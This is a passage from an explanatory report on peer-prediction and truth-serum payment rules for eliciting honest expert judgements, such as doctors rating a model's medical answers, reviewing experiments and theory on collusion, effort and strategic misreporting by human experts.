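| Match one player, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% (all M&M's) | about 5% or less |
| Match one player, equal pay | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Breaking ranks beats unanimity | about $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% (three against one), 11% (near-random claims) | none |
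| Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% (all M&M's) | none |

Two thirds of the players were honest in every round under flat pay, compared with about 15% under the first rule and 20% and 16% under the two rules designed to discourage unanimity.

Gao and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy, because a single claim of M&M's could come from an honest player or from one who always claims M&M's. A simpler method, which checked whether players' claims fitted an equilibrium up to the end of the game, gave almost identical results.

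Players found the profitable equilibria without talking to each other. Under the first rule, a third of them claimed M&M's from the start and another third switched to doing so during the game. When the pay was equal, players still settled on one candy, and some explained afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears because those were slightly more common, at 55%. If the doctors in the running example behaved the same way, they would drift towards rejecting everything.

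Making unanimity unprofitable prevented it but did not make players honest. When players earned more by departing from a unanimous claim than by joining it, more than half made close to random claims, perhaps because they could not work out what the complicated payment table rewarded. This counts against the theoretical repairs, which assume that people who lose a reason to coordinate will tell the truth instead.

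### How far the result applies to experts

The experiment is strong evidence that people will exploit a matching rule, but its comparison with flat pay is less useful for expert work. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, so players on flat pay lost nothing by being honest, whereas a doctor on flat pay can save an hour by not reading. Lehmann makes this objection, and Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. But that effort also makes uninformative equilibria more tempting. Players who always claimed M&M's gained a few dimes per round, while doctors who always approve would collect the matching payment and also avoid the reading.

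Playing repeatedly with the same partners made coordination easier. A buyer could make it harder by pairing experts at random and hiding their colleagues' reports, though contractors who share a Slack channel might still coordinate. The flat-pay players played alone and had no claims to imitate, so part of the gap in honesty may come from seeing what others did rather than from pay.

Kong and colleagues add that the players saw only the payments and that nobody told them honesty was an equilibrium. A real buyer would presumably encourage honesty. The players were also not specialists, and the instructions deliberately presented a false claim as an acceptable move. A physician who approves a dangerous answer violates a professional norm, which may deter some of the behaviour that anonymous players found easy.

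The experiment was unusually favourable to peer prediction, though, because Gao and colleagues set the probabilities themselves and told every player what they were. This guaranteed that the buyer knew the probabilities and that the players shared a common prior. Buyers of medical or legal judgements will rarely be able to count on either. Later experiments with other rules, discussed in the next section, had more mixed results.

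### Bonuses for writing science questions

Some experts have already earned money that depended on other experts' answers. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a test of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They hired specialists to write the questions and paid them a bonus when experts in the same field chose the answer the writer had marked correct. Writers earned a further bonus when skilled people from other fields got the question wrong, even with access to the web.

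The bonus for agreement gave writers a reason to make questions clear and check their own answers. On its own, it would also have rewarded trivially easy questions, for the same reason that the ESP game rewarded the word "lynx". The bonus for outsiders' mistakes counteracted this by paying for knowledge that specialists share and others lack. Coordination was also harder than in the candy game, because an expert who did not work out the answer could only guess among four options, unless the writers and answerers had agreed on a pattern in advance.

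A writer who knows something her colleagues don't will lose money by asking about it, because they will choose a different answer. A mistake shared by the whole field earns the same bonus as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues built GPQA as a test, not as an experiment on pay, so we can't tell from it how much the bonuses improved the questions. The scheme also depends on questions that experts can reason through to a single answer, so it is a better model for buying chemistry test questions than for buying verdicts on a chatbot's reply to a person in distress.

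## Paying experts to predict other experts

The original peer-prediction rule works only if the buyer already knows how often experts approve sound and unsound answers. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, published a rule that gets this knowledge from the experts. Under his Bayesian Truth Serum, the buyer asks each expert for an answer and for a forecast of what share of the group will give each answer. The buyer then pays experts for accurate forecasts, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

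### The formula and a panel of ten

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, set out the formula. A person who gives answer j receives

score = ln(xⱼ / yⱼ) + Σ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ).

Here xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, and yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. The first term, called the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than people forecast. The sum runs over all possible answers, and pₖ is the person's own forecast for answer k. The sum is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

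Suppose 85% of a model's answers are sound and its errors are subtle, so doctors approve 90% of sound answers and 60% of unsound ones. Ten doctors who know these figures judge one answer. Those who approve it forecast that 87% of the panel will approve. Those who reject it forecast 78%, because a doctor who has found a fault thinks others are more likely to have found one too. The table gives the scores for a typical unsound answer and a typical sound one.

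| Answer | Verdict | Doctors | Average forecast | Information score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | Approve | 6 | 83% | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| Unsound | Reject | 4 | 16% | +0.90 | +0.82 |
| Sound | Approve | 9 | 86% | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Sound | Reject | 1 | 14% | −0.33 | −0.38 |

The formula rewards surprisingly common verdicts because they point to the truth. The doctors' forecasts have to allow for the answer being either sound or unsound, but their verdicts reflect only whichever it is. If the answer is unsound, more doctors therefore reject it than the panel forecast, even though most still approve it.

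This corrects the worst problem with paying for matches. In this example, a doctor who finds a fault thinks a colleague has a 78% chance of approving, so a matching bonus would lead her to approve despite the fault. Under Prelec's rule, in a large panel with these proportions, she expects an information score of 0.18 for rejecting and −0.11 for approving. The buyer does not need to know any of the figures she used.

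The rule still depends on the doctors sharing a common prior and expecting each other to be honest. It also does little to reward effort. In the version above, the panel's scores always add up to zero, so honest doctors earn zero on average, before any flat fee. Doctors who approve everything without reading it, and forecast that everyone will, also score zero. Lehmann notes that the rule has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

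### A version for three doctors

Prelec's proof needs a large panel, because in a small one each person's answer noticeably changes the share of the panel giving each answer. If nine doctors approve an answer and everyone forecasts only 1% rejections, a tenth doctor who rejects it gets an information score of ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3, whether or not she found anything wrong with it.

In 2012 Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version that works with as few as three people on yes-or-no questions. Suppose doctor B forecasts that 87% of doctors will approve. If doctor A approves, the buyer raises that forecast to 100%, the highest it can go. If A rejects, the buyer lowers it by the same 13 percentage points, to 74%. The buyer then pays A by scoring the adjusted forecast against doctor C's verdict, using the quadratic rule. If A has found a fault and B has not, A would put the chance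 that C approves at about 80%. That is closer to 74% than to 100%, so A does best to reject. A also earns a score for her own forecast of C's verdict.

Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings later extended the small-panel approach to questions with more than two answers. The small-panel versions suit specialist work better than the original, since few buyers could afford to have dozens of cardiologists judge every item.

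### Finding a minority that is right

A buyer can also use the forecasts to choose between conflicting verdicts. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" verdict, the one whose share of the votes exceeds its average forecast. In the panel of ten, 40% of doctors reject the unsound answer while the average forecast of rejections is 17%, so a buyer using this rule would correctly reject the answer, which a majority vote would have approved. A buyer who knew the doctors' error rates could calculate that the answer is about 80% likely to be unsound, but the rule doesn't require those rates.

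The rule has a mixed record with real people. Lehmann reports that Prelec and colleagues found it was right more often than a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. Wilkening and colleagues reproduced that result in 2022, but in their new study the rule did not significantly beat either alternative. Rutchick and colleagues found no advantage over simpler methods in three studies, though their participants were barely better than chance, so they had little knowledge for any method to find. Palley and Soll tested related ways of combining forecasts. These improved slightly on a simple average in an artificial coin task, and reduced error by only about 1% for basketball games.

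A surprising minority can also be wrong. Suppose four of the ten doctors learned an outdated dose limit and the other six have never heard of it. The four doctors' rejections would be as surprising as if they had spotted a real error, and the rule would select their wrong answer. A buyer should therefore treat a surprisingly popular dissent as a reason to audit the item, not as the final verdict. Flagging items this way requires only one extra question per doctor.

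### What happens when people hear that honesty pays

Prelec recognised that few participants would understand the formula, and suggested just telling them that honesty maximises their pay. Most experiments have done this. Lehmann calls it the intimidation method and objects that such an experiment tests the effect of the statement rather than the formula. As long as participants believe the statement, the researcher doesn't need to calculate any scores.

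The objection matters because of the wording Frank and colleagues used. They told workers on Mechanical Turk that MIT researchers had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling", and that the top third of scorers would get a $0.50 bonus. Workers then tossed a coin five times and earned a cent for each head they reported. Among the 2,032 people who did not see the message, 43% of reported tosses were tails. Among the 1,822 who did, 47% were tails, so the message closed more than half the gap to the 50% expected from honest reporting.

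The formula cannot explain this improvement, because one person's coin toss gives no information about anyone else's. If everyone reported honestly and forecast half heads, reports of heads and tails would both earn an information score of ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, and the extra cent would make heads the better report. In a second experiment, Frank and colleagues had about 3,000 people report dice rolls and showed some of them the score for each possible report. Showing the scores did not significantly improve honesty beyond the message alone.

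Telling people that honesty will pay is often enough to make them more honest. In 2013 Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised, and hid invented ones in the list. People who were told that honesty would pay claimed to recognise fewer invented items, even when they earned money for every item they claimed. In another of their five experiments, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people who only imagined donating said they would give 77%. The imagined figure fell to 47% when people were told that honesty would pay.

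Other results are weaker. Barrage and Lee had students vote on donations to a public good. When the vote was real, 40% voted in favour, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical. The message reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%. It affected only women and inexperienced participants, which is discouraging for using it with experienced specialists.

The best-known study of professionals is a 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, who asked more than 2,000 psychologists about ten questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that a truth serum would reward honest answers with larger donations to charity, and gave a control group no such incentive. Admission rates were slightly higher in the truth serum group, where 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group. This at least suggests that researchers familiar with experiments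 also respond to the message.

But the survey also asked how many offenders would admit what they had done. Van de Schoot and colleagues asked doctoral candidates the same questions in *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* (2021). In one scenario, 31% admitted to gift authorship, which means listing someone as an author who hasn't earned it. The candidates expected only 42% of offenders to admit it, which implies a true rate of about 73%. Lehmann points out that this is contradictory, because the serum makes honesty the best strategy only if everyone else is honest, and these calculations assume that most offenders lie.

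Two studies in philosophy show why one positive result is not enough to rely on. Philipp Schoenegger found that the message changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen then ran a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before anyone collects the data, and found no effect. The two studies used different questions, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but the effect is not dependable.

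### The little evidence on the formulas themselves

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments comes closer to testing the formula. Participants received no statement about honesty but saw their scores after each question, and they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This suggests people can learn from the scores what the formula rewards. An expert who judges hundreds of items could learn the same way, but she could just as well learn to exploit the scores.

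Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran the most relevant experiment for a buyer who worries about effort. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one, and could do a tedious extra task to draw a marble from the true box. One group received a flat fee and another bet on the true box. A third traded in a Bayesian market, where people bet on how many others will give a certain answer. The market's organiser explained the payments in full and did not tell anyone that honesty was best. Traders did more of the extra tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the true box. Paying people to predict each other can therefore increase their effort, at least in a simple task where everyone understands the payments.

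There is less reason to think that a statement about honesty makes experts work harder. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to swear to tell the truth before reporting coin tosses. The oath, which involved no scoring formula, reduced the share of people who told big lies by roughly 27%, but it did not reduce shirking. A doctor can honestly report her first impression without reading the whole answer, and this is of little use to a buyer who needs her to read all of it.

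Lehmann examines more than 25 rules and concludes that nobody can yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The main obstacle is complexity, because a payment formula can't influence people who don't understand how their reports affect their pay. Lehmann would compare every rule with just asking people for their judgement, because a buyer without ground truth would otherwise do that. The rules could easily do worse, by encouraging collusion or weakening an expert's wish to be accurate.

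A buyer could tell experts "you earn most by being honest" anyway, since saying so costs nothing and often helps. But under the truth serum, this is true only if the other experts are honest and share the same prior. In a survey of energy experts that used the serum, forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by 51% or more earned high scores, while a forecast in between earned a negative score. Contractors who compare such scores would soon stop believing the buyer.

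### Scoring a forecast against the crowd's average

In proxy scoring, the buyer takes an ordinary proper scoring rule and replaces the unknown truth with the average of other people's estimates. If a doctor reports a probability q and her colleagues' average is m, the quadratic version pays her 1 − (m − q)². She maximizes her expected payment by reporting the average she expects.

This rewards honesty if she believes that the crowd knows more than she does and expects its average to equal her own estimate. That condition often fails when each colleague sees only part of the evidence. In the running example, half of the answers are sound, and a doctor who finds an answer sound believes there is a 78% chance that it is. If her colleagues report honestly, their average will be 63% for a sound answer and 37% for an unsound one. She therefore expects an average of about 57% and reports that instead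 of 78%. A doctor who finds the answer unsound believes there is a 27% chance that it is sound, but reports 44%.

The gap between the two has shrunk from 51 percentage points to 13. If colleagues reason the same way, it shrinks by three quarters at each further step, until everyone reports 50%, a number they all knew before reading anything. Reports also fall back to common knowledge when a buyer pays for matching answers.

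People may not reason that far, and the experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring made forecasts of unlikely events significantly more accurate than unpaid judgement did, and about as accurate as scoring against the actual outcomes. Court and colleagues had people guess the takings of Australian films and rewarded guesses near the group's median. The guesses beat chance but were much less accurate than the same people's answers to other questions, which were scored against the truth. The difference in questions, rather than the payment rule, may explain the gap.

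Proxy scores could also help a buyer decide which experts to keep. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock used them to score forecasts on questions that had no outcome yet, and combined them with ordinary scores on questions that did. The combination predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than past results alone, and its advantage was largest early on, when few outcomes were known. But these forecasters had been working for scores based on real outcomes. If the buyer tells experts that agreement with the crowd decides who stays, the experts have a reason to move their forecasts towards the crowd's.

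### Two panels that predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting experts at random into two panels and paying each expert more the closer their prediction is to the other panel's median. One person can manipulate a median less easily than a single colleague's report, and experts on separate panels have fewer chances to coordinate.

Experts paid this way can still be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could agree on zero without working, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, they can win only by answering 500 million. The proposal therefore depends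 on recruiting people with strong reputations, and on the others trusting them to do the work.

The formal argument for honesty also depends on the assumption that forecasters share no expectations before they start, so each takes her own evidence as the best guide to everyone else's. This assumption removes the pull towards a common starting point that ruins proxy scoring in the running example, but it poorly describes doctors who all know that a model is usually right.

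To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people on Prolific in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed checks, rushed or gave inconsistent forecasts. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of vaccinated people in India. The researchers assigned them at random to three arms:

- People in the control group received $5 and a chance of $100 in a lottery.
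- People scored on outcomes could win one of five $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to what happened.
- People under reciprocal scoring could win the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

The table shows forecast errors on a scale where zero is the control group's average error and one unit is a standard deviation of that group's errors. Lower numbers mean better forecasts.

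| Group | People | Median error score | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

People under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes (p = 0.40) and more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001). When the researchers compared whole ranges of forecasts instead of single best guesses, people scored on outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring still has the most promising result of any method in this section.

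The participants, however, were predicting superforecasters, who had a proven record, rather than a panel similar to their own. The instructions told them that being accurate was the best way to match the superforecasters, who were themselves competing for prizes based on actual outcomes. Lehmann regards the set-up as closer to proxy scoring, and it also resembles paying people to predict a trusted reviewer. Buyers cannot assume the same result without a panel of proven forecasters, and if they have one, they may not need the other panel.

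The comparison with the control group also favors the method. Researchers told control participants to give opinions as they would in a conversation with friends, and promised them $5 regardless of accuracy. Participants in the other two arms read about superforecasters and learned that the best performers might join them. Some of the improvement could come from asking people to try, which costs a buyer nothing.

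### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method to estimate something that cannot be observed, namely how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. They recruited two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters, and this time the teams did predict each other. Over two weeks, members shared sources and arguments within their own team. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both expected a combination of a mask mandate, mass distribution of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, with a median estimate of 48,000 lives saved that year.

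The similar rankings show that the method can produce stable answers, but not that the answers are right. Both teams had read the same epidemiological models and news. Their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked against the actual count, were much too low. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and the median upper bound, which deaths were given only a 5% chance of exceeding, was 300,000. The country had already recorded almost 317,000 by late September.

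An anonymous survey afterwards gave rare evidence of skilled people misreporting strategically. Of the 19 forecasters who completed it, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. Three said they did so because they might have information the other team lacked, and four because they expected the other team to be biased. On average, the seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15%, but the forecasters had been chosen for their commitment to accuracy.

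In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed using reciprocal scoring for risks to human survival, where forecasters might wait decades to learn the outcome. They would pair each long-run question with one about the other team's median forecast, so that forecasters get feedback within days. They treat this feedback as a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it helps to predict things people can check.

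The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this approach later in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and biosecurity gave their own estimates and predicted what others would estimate. After months of discussion, the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about 1% and the median specialist at about 6%. Reciprocal scores can show which participants understand the other side's views, but they can't determine which side is right. A developer would face the same limit if its psychiatrists held rival standards.

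### Markets that settle on a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes replacing the separate panel with traders who forecast in turn. An ordinary prediction market pays traders who correctly predict an event, and some markets settle disputed outcomes by a vote of token holders. A self-resolving market uses a late trader's forecast to settle the earlier bets, so it needs neither an outcome nor a vote.

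For a medical answer, the market would work like this:

1. A doctor sees all earlier forecasts, reads the answer and states her own probability that it is sound.
2. The market closes with a small, fixed probability. Otherwise the next doctor takes a turn.
3. When it closes, the last few doctors receive a flat fee. Everyone else's pay depends on whether she moved the forecast towards the final one.

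If the final probability is r, a doctor who changes the forecast from q₀ to q earns

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q₀)].

Suppose a doctor raises the forecast from 50% to 78% and the buyer pays $100 per unit. If the final forecast is 90%, she earns about $32. If it is 20%, she loses about $57. A doctor who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so if every doctor in the queue did this without reading the answer, they would earn only the flat fees at the end.

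The final doctor has to see the earlier forecasts, because otherwise the other doctors would shift their reports towards what everyone already believed, as they do under proxy scoring. But letting him see them gives the others a reason to mislead him. Two confident forecasts that roughly agree pay more than two uncertain ones that agree exactly, so a doctor might exaggerate to make him more certain. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by putting enough other doctors between that doctor and the final one. The independent findings of the doctors in between outweigh any one person's influence, and the final forecast becomes a reasonable stand-in for the truth. No doctor can be sure of being among those on a flat fee, because nobody knows when the market will close.

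With the error rates of the running example, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula guarantees that honesty pays best if at least 16 more doctors follow. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula allows for the worst case, but even eight would be too expensive for judging one answer about chest pain. The proof also assumes a common prior and independent errors.

Experiments on earlier versions of the idea have been inconclusive. Lehmann describes one by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij in which markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that closed at random and settled on their last price did as well as ordinary markets. However, few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may have traded as if the true share would decide their pay. Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market, using only 78 people. The self-resolving markets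 did slightly worse, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

### When an expert gains by hiding what she knows

A buyer pays a specialist mainly for knowledge that other people lack, and that is the knowledge these methods are most likely to suppress. Suppose a pharmacologist recognises a rare drug interaction in a model's answer. She gives the answer a 10% chance of being sound, while anyone who misses the interaction gives it 80%.

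Under reciprocal scoring, she has to estimate the chance, s, that the interaction will affect the other panel's median. She then expects a median of (80 − 70s)%, which is her best report under a quadratic rule. If s is 10%, she reports 73%. Reporting her true belief would cost her about $40 for every $100 at stake.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share information. In a team of 50 where each person has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance that nobody finds it. But on average only five people would find it, and they cannot shift the median unless they persuade about twenty others. The approach therefore depends on discussion within the team, which is missing when a developer pays individual contractors to judge thousands of items.

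The truth serum can reward knowledge that only a minority of experts have. If everyone in a large panel forecasts that 13% will reject the answer, the pharmacologist gains by rejecting it as long as more than 13% of the panel has spotted the interaction. Under simple matching, more than half would need to have spotted it. If she alone has spotted it, rejecting the answer still loses her money, because a single rejection is less than the forecast 13%.

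In a self-resolving market, an expert can profit from being the only one who knows something, provided that later traders believe her. Moving the forecast from 80% to 10% earns her about $115 if the market stays there and loses her $136 if it returns to 80%. The full move is therefore worthwhile only if she has at least a 54% chance of convincing the others. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that traders can work out from a forecast what its author saw. In practice, traders may not be able to tell whether a sudden drop to 10% came from a pharmacologist or from someone who misread the question.

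Letting her explain the interaction would help under all of these rules, but only if the people whose reports determine her pay read the explanation before reporting. Their reports would then no longer be independent, and a persuasive mistake could spread as easily as a discovery. If a trusted reviewer can look up the interaction, it is safer to let experts flag such cases and pay them a bonus for each one the reviewer confirms.

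## Peer prediction across many questions

A buyer with many questions can distinguish informed agreement from blanket approval. Two doctors who approve everything will agree about any answer they both judge, and their verdicts will also match if the buyer compares one doctor's verdict on a chest-pain answer with the other's on an answer about an unrelated rash. Careful doctors agree more often about the same answer than about different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh built a payment rule on this difference.

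### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

In the version that Frongillo and colleagues analyse, doctor A earns a point if her verdict on an answer matches doctor B's verdict on the same answer. She loses a point if her verdict matches B's verdict on a different answer that A did not judge.

In the running example, honest doctors match on 63% of shared answers and on 50.5% of unrelated ones (0.45² + 0.55²), so each expects 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 points. The uninformative equilibria still exist, but their expected score is now zero. If both doctors always approve, they match on every shared answer and every unrelated one, so each gets zero. A doctor who approves 45% of answers at random also expects zero.

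The subtraction also removes the incentive to give the more common verdict. When 85% of answers are sound, a doctor who finds a fault in an answer estimates a 54% chance that a colleague will approve it, but colleagues approve 62.5% of all answers. On average, approving would earn her 0.54 − 0.625 = −0.085 points, and rejecting would earn her 0.46 − 0.375 = +0.085.

To cover $20 worth of careful reading, a point must be worth $160 in the original example, and the buyer spends $20 per verdict on average. The catch is that a careful doctor loses $160 on 18.5% of answers, through bad luck. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, reduce this noise by averaging over a whole batch. In their example, hospitals sell labels for medical images whose true diagnosis nobody knows, and each hospital earns

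payment = (share of matches on the same image) − (share of matches across different images).

With 100 shared answers, a careful doctor would average 0.125 points per answer with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A doctor who guesses would average zero with a similar spread. The buyer could then drop fines and pay nothing to anyone whose total is negative. Lucky guessers would earn a little, so the buyer would have to raise the value of a point to about $190 and would spend roughly $24 per verdict. Matching on single questions costs at least $99 for the same incentive.

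These savings depend on the colleague working too, because A's careful reading earns her zero if B reads nothing. The incentive also weakens as the model improves. When 85% of answers are sound, honest doctors expect only 0.064 points, so each point has to be worth roughly twice as much.

### More than two possible answers

The original rule handles only yes-or-no questions and assumes that experts' honest verdicts are positively correlated. In 2016, *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* introduced an extension called Correlated Agreement, which works with any number of categories. It identifies which pairs of reports occur together more often than by chance, then counts those pairs as matches.

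Suppose doctors A and B grade answers as harmless, risky or dangerous, and each grades 30% of answers "risky" and another 30% "dangerous". If they were grading unrelated answers, A would say "risky" and B "dangerous" 9% of the time. If this happens on 12% of the answers they both grade, that pair of grades counts as a match. A doctor with a stricter colleague then has less reason to imitate the colleague's scale. But if "risky" and "dangerous" both match the same grades from B, A earns the same whichever she reports. The rule then gives her no reason to separate risky answers from dangerous ones, which may be the distinction the buyer cares about most.

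The buyer also has to know which pairs are positively correlated. Kong (2019) points out in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that learning this from the reports requires many questions, and that the guarantee of honesty is only approximate with fewer.

### Why scrambling a report never pays

These rules have a common principle: they pay an estimate of the mutual information between two people's reports, meaning how much one report reveals about the other. One simple measure compares the real frequency of each pair of reports with its frequency under pure chance:

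mutual information = Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

In the running example, each of the four possible pairs differs from chance by 0.0625. These differences total 0.25, which is twice the Dasgupta-Ghosh score of 0.125.

Measures of this kind cannot rise when someone replaces her report with something that depends only on her own signal and chance. A doctor who reads carefully but reverses a fifth of her verdicts at random would cut her expected score from 0.125 to 0.075. If she ignored what she read, it would be zero. Someone paid the mutual information therefore has nothing to gain by distorting her signal.

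Mutual information is hard to estimate because the buyer sees a limited number of reports. The argument holds exactly only if the payment equals the mutual information on average. No formula achieves this with a fixed number of questions for the standard measure, which Claude Shannon defined with logarithms.

### Kong's determinant rule

Kong found a measure that does allow it. For yes-or-no verdicts, the buyer splits the shared answers into two groups of at least two and calculates for each group

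D = (both approve × both reject) − (only A approves × only B approves).

For each group of answers, D is the determinant of the table that counts the doctors' verdicts. Each doctor's payment is D for the first group multiplied by D for the second. Suppose that in one group both doctors approve two answers, both reject two, A alone approves one, and B alone approves none. D is then 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4. If D is 3 in the other group, each doctor earns 12 points. A doctor who approves everything always gets D = 0 and so earns nothing.

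The rule needs twice as many shared questions as there are answer options, so four for a yes-or-no verdict and ten for a five-point scale. It requires two participants and no knowledge of their error rates or beliefs. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, provided that each participant uses the same strategy on every question, which is a stronger guarantee than the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule gives. If a colleague reverses every verdict, D tends to be negative in both groups, so the product still tends to be positive.

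A flat fee would also pass that test, since nobody can gain by lying when pay is fixed. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) therefore adds the requirement that honesty pay strictly more than uninformative reporting when the others are honest. The guarantee covers reporting but not effort, and Kong acknowledges that no such rule can motivate people to work when their colleagues do not.

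Four questions are enough in theory, but paying doctors for batches of four would work badly in practice. Honest doctors in the running example would earn an average of only 1/64 of a point per batch, so a point would have to be worth $5,120 to cover $80 worth of reading. A careful doctor would earn nothing on 93% of batches, win $5,120 on about 4% and owe $5,120 on nearly 3%. Larger batches make the payments steadier.

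Better mathematics will not remove the main restrictions. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that no mutual-information payment works with three or fewer shared questions, and that Kong's measure is the only one that works for yes-or-no reports on four or five questions. With six or more, there are alternatives. The paper also gives a version of the rule with the least possible noise for any fixed number of questions. If the buyer chooses the number of questions at random, another of the paper's measures needs fewer than three on average.

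Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, extends the limits to longer scales. Any payment with these properties on a fixed number of questions needs at least twice as many questions as answer options. If two experts use scales of different lengths, the expected payment to the one with the longer scale must be exactly zero. A psychiatrist who rates replies from 1 to 5 could therefore expect to earn nothing from comparison with a colleague who only approves or rejects. The same happens if both use the 1 to 5 scale but she never gives one of the five scores. Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, design payments for groups in which some people report probabilities and others only categories, but they assume that everyone knows how each group's signals relate to the truth.

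### Correcting for a colleague's mistakes

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) develops rules that pay for probabilities instead of verdicts. The buyer scores a doctor's probability against a colleague's verdict, as in proxy scoring, but adjusts the payment for how often colleagues are wrong.

Let e₁ be the chance that a colleague rejects a sound answer, and e₀ the chance that a colleague approves an unsound one. Let S₁ and S₀ be the scores that a proper scoring rule would give the doctor's report if the answer were sound or unsound. She receives

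- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the colleague approves
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the colleague rejects.

In the running example, e₁ is 0.3 and e₀ is 0.2. A doctor who reports 95% under a $100 quadratic rule receives $153.75 if the colleague approves and pays $26.25 if the colleague rejects. If the answer is sound, the colleague approves 70% of the time, so her average payment is $99.75, exactly what the ordinary quadratic rule would pay if the buyer knew the truth. This removes the reason she would have under proxy scoring to shade her report towards the crowd.

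The buyer can estimate the doctors' error rates from how often one doctor approves an answer, how often two both approve it, and how often three all approve it. Suppose 85% of answers are sound, and doctors approve 70% of sound answers and 20% of unsound ones. The three frequencies are then 62.5%, 42.25% and about 29.3%. Only one other explanation fits these numbers. It swaps the labels "sound" and "unsound", so that 15% of answers are sound and doctors approve 20% of those and 70% of the rest. A buyer who knows whether most answers are sound can tell which explanation is right.

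This is close to Dawid and Skene's method and has the same weakness, because shared mistakes look like accuracy. The correction also relies on average error rates, so it fails on an item where an expert knows her colleagues will err. Suppose the pharmacologist who gives an answer a 10% chance of being sound is certain that her colleague will miss the drug interaction and approve it. Her honest report loses $29, while claiming the answer is certainly sound earns $160. The correction makes lying more attractive to her, since under an ordinary quadratic score against the colleague's verdict, honesty would have earned $19 and the false claim $100.

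### How well the assumptions fit expert work

All of these rules assume that the questions look alike before anyone reads them, but real batches mix topics. If a model is usually right about colds and usually wrong about rare cancers, two doctors can approve every cold answer and reject every cancer answer without reading further. With equal numbers of each, their verdicts match on all shared answers and on half of unrelated ones, which earns them 0.5 points instead of 0.125. A buyer can prevent this by comparing cold answers only with other cold answers, but then needs enough answers of each kind.

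The experts' work also has to overlap, so the buyer needs two verdicts per answer instead of one, or three for surrogate scoring. Having a second doctor judge only a tenth of the answers saves money, but each point must then be worth ten times as much, as with rare audits, and the doctors must not know which answers they share.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem because they raise pay. Two doctors who always make the same mistakes would each expect to earn 1 − 0.505 = 0.495 points, four times as much as equally accurate doctors who err independently. A buyer who kept the best-paid experts would end up with a panel from one school of thought.

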